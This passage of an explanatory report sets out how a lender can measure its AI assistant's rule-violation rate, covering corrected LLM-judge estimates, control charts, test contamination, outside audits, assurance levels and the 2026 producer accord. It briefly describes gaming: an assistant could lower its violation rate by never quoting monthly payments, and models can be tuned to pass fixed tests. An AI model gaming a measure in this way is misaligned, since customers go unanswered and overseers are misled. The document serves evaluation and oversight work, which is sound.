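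Lee and colleagues also worked out when a calibrated judge beats using the same labels on a random sample. The judge does best when about half the outputs are wrong. By their condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both at that violation rate, but about 97% when only 3% of outputs are wrong. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough to beat hand labelling. One judge passed on an easier benchmark, so the lender should check its own figures. A judge that looks for promises of approval may well be more accurate than one that guesses which answer people like better.

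#### Where the correction breaks down

The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags at random. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator, so the correction is least reliable for the least accurate judges, whose results need the most correction.

The correction can even produce a negative error rate, which is impossible. Ravikumar had 201 hand labels, but for a catalogue of films only three were for titles that did not exist. With so little evidence about how the judge treated such titles, the correction gave three of the four models a negative rate. The same could happen to the lender as its assistant improves. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of acceptable drafts and one month flags only 2.8% of all drafts, the corrected rate is −0.2%. The sensible reading is that the true rate is low and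 the specificity estimate is slightly off.

Comparing two models is riskier than measuring one because the judge's error rates can differ between them. The correction stays valid if violations become more or less common, but not if those error rates change, so calibrating a judge once and using it for every supplier can give misleading comparisons. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* by having Mistral Large mark biology answers from two smaller models. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

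| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | n/a |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction, each model calibrated separately | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared calibration made the error in the raw scores worse and showed no uncertainty about which model was better. Calibrating separately avoided this false confidence but gave an interval too wide to use. Prediction-powered inference, another way of combining hand labels and judge verdicts, did rank the right model higher but overstated its lead.

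On mathematics questions, the judge's error rates for the two models differed by no more than chance could explain. The correction with shared calibration still put Gemma 3 about nine points behind, although the two models were practically tied. When the expected difference between models is small, finding no clear difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify shared calibration. The lender should label each supplier's drafts separately, especially since a judge may favour drafts from its own model family.

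Ravikumar found that the F1 score, which many researchers use to choose a judge, barely separated good counters from bad ones. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are real cases with the share of real cases flagged. A common text-matching rule scored 0.857 and an LLM judge 0.904, yet the rule overstated the share of titles in the catalogue by 14 points and the judge understated it by only four. Even a checker that called every title real scored 0.782. Ravikumar therefore chose the judge by its net bias, the difference between the share it reports and the share people find. Net bias is a good guide only near the violation rate at which it was measured, because misses and false alarms stop cancelling out when violations become more or less common.

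### When a judge is worth having

A judge that has no advantage over hand labelling in one month may still be worthwhile over a year. One reader takes 110 hours to label 2,200 drafts. The lender can do this once, reuse the results, and then pay only $300 a month for the judge instead of spending another 110 hours on labelling every month.

The judge is also much better at measuring changes in the rate than the rate itself. If the lender has overestimated the judge's specificity, the corrected rate will be too high in March and about equally too high in April, so the error largely disappears when the lender subtracts one from the other. With 100,000 drafts judged each month, the margin of error on the change is about ±0.2 percentage points, compared with ±1.5 points for two hand-labelled samples of 1,000.

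This works only if the judge's error rates stay stable. Suppose its specificity falls from 97% to 96%, perhaps because the assistant has started writing longer messages. The judge then flags 6.43% of drafts, and the lender, still using the old specificity, calculates a rate of 4.2%, even though the true rate has not changed. The lender therefore needs to label some new drafts by hand every month, and to recalibrate whenever the judge, the assistant or the rules change.

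A judge is also good at finding violations. About 47% of the drafts it flags really do break the rules, compared with 3% of random drafts. Staff who read 300 flagged drafts would find about 140 violations in 15 hours, whereas 300 random drafts would yield about nine. These violations help engineers repair the assistant, but staff cannot use them to estimate the judge's sensitivity, because they don't include the violations it missed.

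They can still improve the estimate of the violation rate if staff also read drafts that the judge passed. Suppose staff label 300 of the 5,460 flagged drafts and find 140 violations, then label 700 of the other 94,540 and find three. The lender scales up each group separately:

5,460 × 140/300 + 94,540 × 3/700 ≈ 2,548 + 405 = 2,953 violations, or 3.0%

The margin is about ±0.6 points, compared with ±1.1 for 1,000 drafts drawn without using the judge. It is only approximate because staff found just three violations among the passed drafts, and each stands for 135 others. The method requires no assumptions about the judge's error rates, so a worse judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

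If the lender already has 1,000 labels from an ordinary random sample, it can use prediction-powered inference instead. Suppose staff find violations in 3.4% of the sample, and the judge flags 6.2% of those same drafts but only 5.46% of the whole month's. The sample probably contains more bad drafts than usual, so the lender adjusts the hand count downwards:

3.4% + 0.46 × (5.46% − 6.2%) ≈ 3.1%

The weight of 0.46 depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the staff's. A useless judge would get a weight close to zero, leaving the lender with its hand count. With the lender's judge, the margin falls from ±1.1 to about ±0.8 points. Lee and colleagues show that this method gives biased results if the labelled drafts have a different violation rate from the rest, so the lender should not use it with cases collected from complaints.

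| How the lender uses its labels | Labels | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate the judge on 200 acceptable drafts and 200 violations | 400 | ±2.8 points |
| Label random drafts, no judge | 400 | ±1.7 points |
| Label random drafts, no judge | 1,000 | ±1.1 points |
| Label random drafts, with prediction-powered inference | 1,000 | ±0.8 points |
| Label 300 flagged and 700 passed drafts | 1,000 | ±0.6 points |
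| Calibrate the judge on 2,000 acceptable drafts and 200 violations | 2,200 | ±0.9 points |
| Label random drafts, no judge | 2,200 | ±0.7 points |

Readers of the report need to know which method the lender used. Fiedler recommends stating whether the figure is raw or corrected, how many labels went into the calibration, whether several models shared that calibration, and the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with intervals. If J is low, the lender should make a weaker claim rather than look for a formula that produces a better figure.

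### Keeping the count comparable over time

A rise in the assistant's rate of rule-breaking outputs from 3% in March to 4% in June could mean that the lender's assistant got worse, or that a strict new reader joined the team in May. Under the network's guidance, evaluators must therefore use the same scoring criteria and graders whenever they compare results. They have more freedom in how they prompt the models, because different models may need different prompts to perform as well as they can.

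To detect changes in how strictly its readers grade, the lender can keep a reference set of, say, 100 old drafts with settled labels, half of them violations. Each month, staff mix these with the new drafts and grade them all. To stop readers from recognising old drafts, the lender should remove the dates and choose the 100 in rotation from a larger collection. The judge can regrade the same drafts every time because it has no memory of earlier months.

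If the rules change, staff should grade one month's sample under both versions. Suppose 12 of 400 drafts break version 3 and 18 break version 4. The lender then knows that the rise from 3% to 4.5% came from the new rules, and can mark the rule change on its chart.

A control chart shows which monthly changes are too large to be ordinary chance. Factories have used such charts for about a century. The lender plots each month's rate and draws limits three standard errors above and below the usual one. With 400 drafts a month and a usual rate of 3%, the limits are:

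0.03 ± 3 × √(0.03 × 0.97 / 400), or about 0.4% to 5.6%

In a sample of 400, two to 22 violations is within the limits. If nothing changes, a month will fall outside them about once in 30 years, so staff can take an alarm seriously. But the chart is slow to show small changes. If the true rate doubled to 6%, the chart would have about a 60% chance of showing it in the first month. If the rate rose to 4%, the chance would be only about 5%. A common extra rule is to investigate after eight months in a row above the usual rate, even if all eight are within the limits.

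A chart of the share of drafts the judge flags reacts much faster, because it covers all 100,000 drafts. Its limits would be about 5.2% and 5.7%, and a rise in the true rate to 4% would push the flagged share to 6.3%. But limits this narrow would also cause alarms over harmless changes, such as more people applying for loans in January. The lender should therefore set the limits from the variation it sees during the first year rather than from the formula.

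When a chart shows a jump, the reference set helps explain it. In this example, staff normally flag about 50 of the 100 reference drafts.

| New drafts flagged, out of 400 | Reference drafts flagged, out of 100 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50 | The assistant got worse, or customers are asking harder questions |
| 24 | 64 | The readers became stricter |
| 12 | 36 | The readers became more lenient, which may be hiding a rise |

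The last row would look perfectly normal on the control chart alone.

### Keeping test items from the producer

Researchers call it contamination when a model has trained on the questions in a test. It can happen by accident, because producers collect training text from all over the internet. It can also happen partly or wholly on purpose, when a producer keeps adjusting a model until it does well on a popular test.

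NIST started a programme in July 2026, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), to get around this problem. Researchers and other data owners provide original datasets that nobody else can see, and a task to perform on them. Producers volunteer their models, and NIST runs every model on the same data in a closed environment and scores them all the same way. NIST plans to publish each model's name and scores, with the uncertainty, according to its *Overview & Road Map* (2026).

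AITE cannot yet help the lender choose a model. It began with results from a single model and three image-analysis tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks eventually. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* reports that the agency warned against assuming that results on so few tasks predict performance elsewhere, and said that publishing a result is not an endorsement of the product. Participation is voluntary, so a producer that expects a poor score can decline to take part.

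Test questions are harder to keep secret when the model runs on the producer's computers, because the evaluator has to send them there. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements for outside testing do too little to protect evaluators' private material. In August 2026, Google DeepMind described a pilot that tries to protect both sides. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, explain how a secure computing environment can hide the questions from the producer and the model's weights from the evaluator. AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute used this environment to test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined makes the software, so it has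 an interest in presenting the pilot as a success.

The producer would find it harder to train for the lender's test than for a public testing agency's, because the lender draws a fresh random sample each time. The producer's computers process every message that the assistant answers, but the producer does not know which 1,000 the lender will sample, and customers have not yet written next month's messages. The lender does need to protect the labels, the reference set and the private prompts for detecting model changes, because it uses them repeatedly. Where it can, it should get the producer to agree in the contract not to train on the lender's data.

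The lender's own engineers can spoil a test in the same way. If they keep rewriting the assistant's instructions until it passes a fixed set of prompts, they learn only that it passes those prompts. The network's guidance recommends splitting test items into a handful for exploring, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for a final test that nobody looks at beforehand. These percentages are only a starting point. A fifth of 400 items is only 80, and even if the assistant passed all 80, its violation rate could still be almost 4%. The lender can let its engineers tune on every fixed prompt it has, as long as the figure it reports comes from new messages.

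### What the official guidance adds

Much of the recent guidance is about benchmarks, but the lender needs to test one product on its own messages. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft is meant for deployers as well as producers and outside testers, and covers how to choose and run benchmarks and how to analyse and report the results. NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective, but thinks they are useful to organisations short of time or expertise. The lender could use a benchmark to narrow ten possible models to three, then grade those three models' drafts itself.

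The network builds on that draft and adds practical advice for outside testers. Several of its points apply equally well to a deployer:

- Start with a small run to find faults in the test before paying for a full one.
- Check an LLM judge against human labels on a representative sample.
- Log the judge's work as fully as the model's.
- Read the transcripts, because an average can hide misunderstood instructions or unexpected refusals.

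However, the guidance does not explain how to build a new test or interpret the results, the two things the lender most needs to do.

NIST's draft of AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer to filling this gap. The draft, on which NIST took comments until October, describes how organisations can design assessments around their own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages, which the lender could apply to refusal letters.

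| Stage | What the lender would do |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organise | Decide that it needs to know whether letters give the real reason for a refusal |
| Define and construct | Write the constraint, choose the sample and prepare a form that shows the loan file |
| Apply and measure | Have two people label 400 letters and settle their disagreements |
| Synthesise and interrogate | Work out the margin, list what the test left out and decide whether to keep sending the letters |

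The framework does not supply a pass mark or a list of required tests. Marks, a risk consultant, regards this as a strength, because organisations can become very good at proving they completed an assessment without finding out whether they assessed the right risk. But two lenders could both follow the framework and produce rates that can't be compared. To get comparable figures, an industry would still have to agree on common rules and sampling methods.

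Marks also points to the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people treat it as a target. If the lender rewarded customer service for a low violation rate, customer service could most easily lower it by having the assistant never quote monthly payments. No message would then break the interest-rate rule, but customers who asked what they would pay would get no answer. The network sees a related danger in automatic grading, which can lead testers to favour whatever a machine can score easily. The lender should therefore have its readers record whether each sampled draft answered the customer's question, and report the results beside the violation rate.

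## Using outside auditors and reading their reports

When the lender reports its own violation rate, regulators and customers have to trust the staff who measured it. The lender has to trust the producer about things it cannot learn from any sample of messages, such as how carefully the producer tests an update before releasing it. Outside auditors can reduce the need for trust in both cases, but this takes two audits, and the lender can normally commission only one.

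### Auditing the producer and auditing the lender

The producer usually commissions the audit of its own company, and the lender reads a summary. The lender can decide what the audit of its assistant covers, because it commissions that audit itself.

| | Audit of the producer | Audit of the lender's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who usually commissions it | The producer | The lender's risk committee |
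| What the auditor examines | Models, safeguards, security and management | Messages, records, rules, the gate and the checkers |
| A finding it could support | The producer tested last month's update before releasing it | Fewer than 1% of the messages sent in March broke a rule |
| What it cannot establish | How often the assistant leaves out an interest rate | How the producer trained the model, or how the next update will behave |

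The lender has good reason to read the producer's audit, because the producer's computers process what borrowers write about their debts and that information needs to be secure. But an auditor who tests whether a model will help with cyberattacks isn't checking what it tells borrowers about late fees.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a whole system from an accurate finding about one part. For example, an auditor may have examined the producer's best-known model while the lender rents a smaller one, or tested the model with filters that the lender's version lacks. Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe in combination. A model that refuses every harmful request in a chat could still do damage once someone connects it to a billing system.

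The lender can base the audit of its assistant on ISAE 3000, an international standard that accountants use for assurance on subjects other than past financial statements. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* recommends the standard for AI and lists the roles it separates. BABL AI sells AI audits, but the roles are useful whoever does the work. At the lender, customer service is responsible for the assistant, the checkers measure the violation rate, the risk committee commissions the audit and an outside firm does it. The report is intended for the board and the regulator.

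The auditor should compare the log with the email service's count, then draw its own sample from the log. Having two people read 1,000 messages takes about 100 hours and costs $20,000 at an invented rate of $200 an hour. If 0.3% of sent messages break a rule, the sample will contain about three violations, and the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 0.9%. The auditor could say the rate is below 1%, but could not confirm the lender's figure of 0.3%.

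### Four levels of assurance

A company can call both a three-week test and a three-year investigation an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. They judged feasibility as of January 2026 and describe their cost estimates as highly uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible | Cost |
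|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its reasoning; a few internal documents. Takes weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Already | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; interviews with staff. Takes months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | By mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
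| AAL-3, high | Everything inside the models, and any decision or process in the company, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

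An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor will probably miss abilities that take skill to bring out and cannot tell whether staff follow the written procedures. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied on OpenAI for much of its information, seems close to this level.

The lender needs an audit at AAL-2 to learn whether the producer tested last month's update. At that level, auditors repeat some of the producer's tests, read the records of release decisions and ask staff how they make those decisions in practice. They also check that the model they examined is the one customers receive, which the lender cannot do for itself. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting of good results, but a producer determined to hide a system from them probably still could.

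Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced general-purpose models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expect AAL-3 and AAL-4 to become feasible on those dates only with heavy investment in technology, such as ways to account for all the computing power a company uses. AAL-4 is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as two governments checking each other's compliance with an agreement. A lender choosing a supplier doesn't need that much certainty.

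### Independence rules and the AEF-1 standard

Brundage and colleagues take most of their safeguards from financial auditing:

- Lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team discloses any they hold.
- An audit firm does not depend on one client for a large part of its income, and keeps audits strictly apart from consulting.
- People who move between an auditor and a producer, in either direction, wait for a set period first.
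- Contracts follow standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor.
- The company may correct factual errors in a draft, but its objections go on record.

The income rule will be hard to apply. Other professions often consider a firm too dependent on one client when that client provides 10% or 15% of its yearly fees. A small audit firm that earns $3 million a year and does one AAL-1 audit for $600,000 gets 20% of its income from that client. There are few advanced AI companies to audit, and perhaps a few hundred people work full time on assessing their models' safety. The paper therefore accepts that AI may need a higher threshold, and that a recent employee of a producer might work on a narrow technical part of an audit, as long as the auditor discloses and justifies the exception.

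AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the first standard written for evaluators of advanced AI. Eight organisations founded the forum in December 2025, including METR, the think tank RAND and AVERI, where Brundage works. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators who follow AEF-1 state who they are, what they examined, how the company limited their access and what it stopped them from publishing. They disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Their pay does not depend on the result, and they choose their own methods and criteria instead of merely confirming the company's.

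AEF-1 makes reports easier to compare, but disclosing a conflict doesn't remove it. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to work for the producer again and still soften a finding. The forum's members also have an interest in a standard they can meet. Even so, a lender that receives a report without these disclosures has a simple reason to ask for them.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

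Suppliers are more likely to send the lender a certificate than an audit report. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines for governing the AI an organisation builds or uses. To be certified, an organisation must assess its AI risks, consider the effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong. A certification body checks that it does these things, usually with yearly visits over three years.

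The certificate applies to the management system, not the quality of the outputs, because the standard sets no maximum error rate. The lender could earn one itself even if 3% of its drafts broke a rule, provided it had measured the problem, made someone responsible and started on a plan to fix it. The certificate still has some value, because a supplier without such routines is less likely to notice a fault or tell its customers about it. The lender should read the scope printed on the certificate, which may cover only some of the supplier's products, and ask which of the standard's controls the supplier left out and why.

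Some newer schemes add technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the company AIUC. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1. SOC 2 is a long-established examination of a service company's controls over matters such as security, and AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. Quarterly tests give the lender more recent evidence than a yearly visit, but unless they use the lender's rules, the lender still has to count violations of those rules itself.

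### What the largest producers have promised

On 29 September 2026, senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They represented Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, which some reports call xAI and others SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it sets out four layers of control for advanced models:

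1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The layers resemble a bank's three lines, with the outside auditor added. The accord gave no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force in December.

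| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The order of the dates is odd, because an auditor needs criteria before starting work and the companies have another month to settle their standards. These standards are also internal, so the first auditors may test each company against rules it wrote for itself. The auditor's task isn't entirely clear either. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls work, but the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which is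 a different job.

#### What the accord leaves open

Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on them.

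The companies hire the auditors, so they presumably choose and pay them too. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline. Under the published commitments, findings go to a board committee, with no stated duty to show them to customers. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) adds that the accord names no auditors and is not legally binding. A company that hired no auditor would face embarrassment but no fine. According to Mascellino, Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

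Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments, and would gain if the rules required accreditation. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary tagged with the name of the audit firm A-LIGN, makes a similar call for rules. It argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who charge less for worse work. Such firms would benefit from that protection, but the danger is real, because a producer has little reason to pay more for a thorough audit if customers see only the words "independently audited".

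The accord does not help customers of companies that did not sign it. If the lender rented its model from Mistral or DeepSeek, it would have to ask for an audit itself.

#### The producers' position

Before the accord, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members develop advanced models, described its members' approach. Under this approach, a company's internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside assessors can complement both stages "where appropriate" by confirming the company's results, adding a separate method or supplying expertise that the company lacks.

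These are sensible uses for outsiders, and producers have good reasons to limit access. Leaked instructions for getting around a safeguard could help criminals, and stolen weights would be very valuable. But if the producer decides when outside assessment is appropriate, it can skip the assessment most likely to embarrass it. The accord reduces this freedom a little, since the six companies have promised to hire an auditor, but they can still decide how much that auditor sees.

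OpenAI has also published guidance on third-party evaluations, arguing that a common playbook could strengthen confidence in how AI companies assess their own systems. The guidance covers how to design realistic tests, judge whether safeguards work, and reproduce and document findings. Better methods would make outside evaluations more useful, but they would not settle who picks the evaluator. Desai's invented firm could follow good methods and still have a narrow scope.

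Even an independent auditor can get wrong answers from a bad test, and audit methods still need work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want them to, and that assessors disagree about which risks matter most.

### What laws add

#### Bills in the United States

No federal law requires AI companies to have an outside audit. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan making this complaint, and she co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act in response. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the bill has supporters in both parties and would put a civilian agency in charge of overseeing the most advanced models.

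Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the bill but says it lacks records made at the time of each decision and truly independent verification. Without them, Germer argues, oversight begins too late. The need for such records also led the lender to log every verdict as it happens. An auditor who has only people's recollections after an accident cannot establish much. Trahan has revised the bill since Germer wrote.

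The Center for Democracy and Technology's overview of proposals for outside assessment covers state bills, executive actions and industry plans as well as proposals in Congress. A federal law could add the legal force that the accord lacks. But the FRONTIER Act deals with the most advanced models, so the lender would still be responsible for checking its refusal letters.

#### The EU's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has given the European Commission binding powers to evaluate general-purpose models, either to check whether a producer complies or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine the producer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A producer that refused to cooperate with an evaluation could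 therefore be fined, whereas under the White House accord it would risk only criticism.

The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these producers. Brundage and colleagues explain that companies that sign it must have independent external evaluations, as long as they can find qualified assessors. In return, signing makes it easier to show that they comply with the Act. Many developers had signed by January 2026, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not. Few people do this work, so the exception for a shortage of assessors could be a large one.

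### Who pays the auditor

Brundage and colleagues want to replace the system in which companies pay their own auditors. They do not recommend any one alternative because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, although the incentives each creates are easier to compare.

| Who pays | What helps the auditor get more work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | Keeping the client happy | A lenient report may win the next contract |
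| A voluntary fund filled by producers | Satisfying whoever runs the fund | Producers may steer the fund together, or leave it |
| A compulsory levy on producers | Satisfying the body that spends the money | The industry may gain influence over that body |
| An insurer | Predicting claims accurately | Harm that never leads to a claim does not count |
| Business customers | Answering the customers' questions | Each customer may wait for another to pay |
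| The state | Meeting the agency's aims | Politics may decide what the auditor examines |

Paying auditors from a common fund would make their next fee depend less on a favourable report. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, and that the Frontier Model Forum provide the first money. That would be quick to arrange, but the forum belongs to the companies being assessed. Unless somebody else chose the auditors, those companies would still be hiring them as a group. The successful scheme in Gujarat paid auditors centrally, assigned them at random and repeated measurements.

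A levy would be harder to escape, and it need not be large. Auditing six companies at AAL-2 for $1 million each would cost $6 million a year. If their combined sales were $60 billion (an invented figure), a levy of 0.01% would cover that. Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least at the lower levels. Someone would still have to give an organisation the power to collect the money and choose the auditors.

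Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they want an accurate report. But they care mainly about losses they would have to cover. If a borrower never learns that a message left out the interest rate, nobody makes a claim, so the insurer's auditor has little reason to look for such messages. An insurer's auditor is better suited to risks such as stolen data, which lead to large claims.

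Government evaluators may depend on a producer's goodwill even if they don't need its fees. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that CAISI, the US agency that tested DeepSeek's model, is not independent of the industry, because it works through voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself their main point of contact in government. Evaluators who take no money at all have the same problem, because a producer that dislikes a report can refuse to share its next model. A new way of paying auditors would therefore help much less if producers could still choose who gets access.

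The lender can apply the same reasoning on a small scale. The risk committee could agree a flat fee in advance and let the auditor choose the sample. Several lenders could also pay into a fund run by their trade association, and the association would assign the auditors by lot.

### Reading an audit report

Suppose the producer sends the lender an eight-page summary of an outside audit. According to the summary, the auditor found no evidence that the model could reliably help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The lender's assistant uses the 15 January 2026 version of the model.

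| Question | Answer in the invented summary | What the lender can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| What was the scope? | Cyberattacks and biological weapons; security and accuracy excluded | Nothing about late fees or the safety of borrowers' data |
| Which version did the auditor test, and when? | The version of 20 October 2025, in November 2025 | The findings may not hold for the version that the lender uses |
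| What access did the auditor have? | Three weeks of queries, and written answers from staff | AAL-1 at most |
| Who chose the tests? | The producer supplied them and the auditor ran them | The producer's figures can be reproduced, but the tests may have been easy |
| Who could edit the findings? | The producer's lawyers approved the text | The auditor may have softened or left out a finding |
| What would make the report out of date? | No answer | The lender has to decide this for itself |

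The lender should also check how the conclusion is worded, because "no evidence" means little unless the report gives the number of attempts and how skilled the auditor was. If the auditor made 300 attempts and all failed, the true success rate could still be about 1%, so a criminal who tried 1,000 times might succeed about ten times.

An auditor should explain what the tests were for. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state their aim and the kind of use they had in mind, since a test that imitates an ordinary customer may reveal little about an expert attacker. Evaluators may withhold dangerous details and the tricks that got past a safeguard, according to a summary of the Canadian advice by UK AISI, Britain's institute for testing advanced AI. Missing test questions therefore shouldn't make the lender suspicious.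 The auditor has less excuse for leaving out what access it had, because publishing that would rarely help an attacker.

Customers will often see only a shortened version of the audit report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the board the full report and the public a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The lender can ask for that statement and for a list of anything the producer removed. It can also ask whether the producer commissioned other audits in the same period, since a company that hired three auditors could send customers only the most favourable report.

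A good report also states the conditions under which its conclusions hold. If this one doesn't, the lender can list the events that might invalidate them: a new model version, a change to the filters, a connection to new software or a serious incident. The contract should oblige the producer to announce these events, and the lender may detect some unannounced ones with its private prompts. When one occurs, the lender should ask the producer whether the auditor has examined it, and treat the report as a description of an older system until the auditor has done so.

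## Testing the checkers and acting on what they find

Outside auditors may visit the lender once a year, but the gate could stop catching violations or the readers could grow careless in any week. The lender has to test both between audits and decide in advance what it will do after a bad result.

### Back-checks and seeded tests

In a back-check, the contractor re-reads some of the drafts that the lender's readers have graded, without seeing their verdicts. The readers do not know which drafts the contractor will pick. Most should be drafts that the readers passed, because those contain any violations they missed. Suppose the readers found 30 violations in 1,000 drafts, and the contractor re-reads 200 of the other 970 and finds two more. Scaled up to all 970, that is about ten missed violations, so the readers caught roughly 30 of 40, and the violation rate was 4% rather than 3%. But two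 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The number missed could be anywhere from three to 35, so the lender should combine several months of back-checks before it blames anyone.

Seeded tests avoid this shortage of violations because staff plant known ones. Suppose they write 50 drafts that each break a rule and send them through the gate among ordinary traffic, with a safeguard behind the gate so that none reaches a customer. The gate catches 44, or 88%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 76% to 94%, so the result is consistent with the lender's assumed 90% sensitivity but does not establish it. A gate that caught only 80% of violations would still catch 44 or more of the 50 in about one test in ten, and it would let through 600 violations a month instead of the 300 expected at 90%.

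The lender can't prove that the sensitivity is exactly 90%, however many seeds it plants, so it has to choose a margin of error it can accept. The formula used for the violation rate gives about 140 seeds for a margin of five points and about 385 for three points. The lender could reach 385 by planting 50 seeds a month for eight months, as long as nobody changes the gate during that time.

Even 385 seeds can overstate how many errors a checker catches, because planted errors tend to be easier to spot than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed code for computer chips and missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only nine of 504 artificial ones in the same designs. One likely reason is that an artificial bug changed a single visible symbol, while the real ones came from language models and sat in code that looked right. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL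 Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a wider gap for AI answers to database questions. Checks that relied on an LLM judge held back 70 to 90% of planted errors, but the system as a whole held back only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The lender should therefore base its seeds on violations that customers or readers have found, and report the back-checks beside the seeded result.

The seeds also have to cover different kinds of error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, such as a detail deleted from the text. The lender's interest-rate rule is also about an omission. Severity matters too, since *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that detection generally rose as errors became more blatant.

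Staff should plant acceptable drafts as well. The reviewers in *RTLReviewBench* rejected more than a fifth of correct designs, which a test containing only violations would not have revealed.

### How well people catch AI errors

The lender should give the same seeds to its readers, because people miss many of AI systems' errors. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to rate teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI judge's scores. The researchers had changed 26 of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The raters knew the AI could be wrong, but they objected to only 44% of the altered scores, and to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the four-point changes and 29% of the two-point ones.

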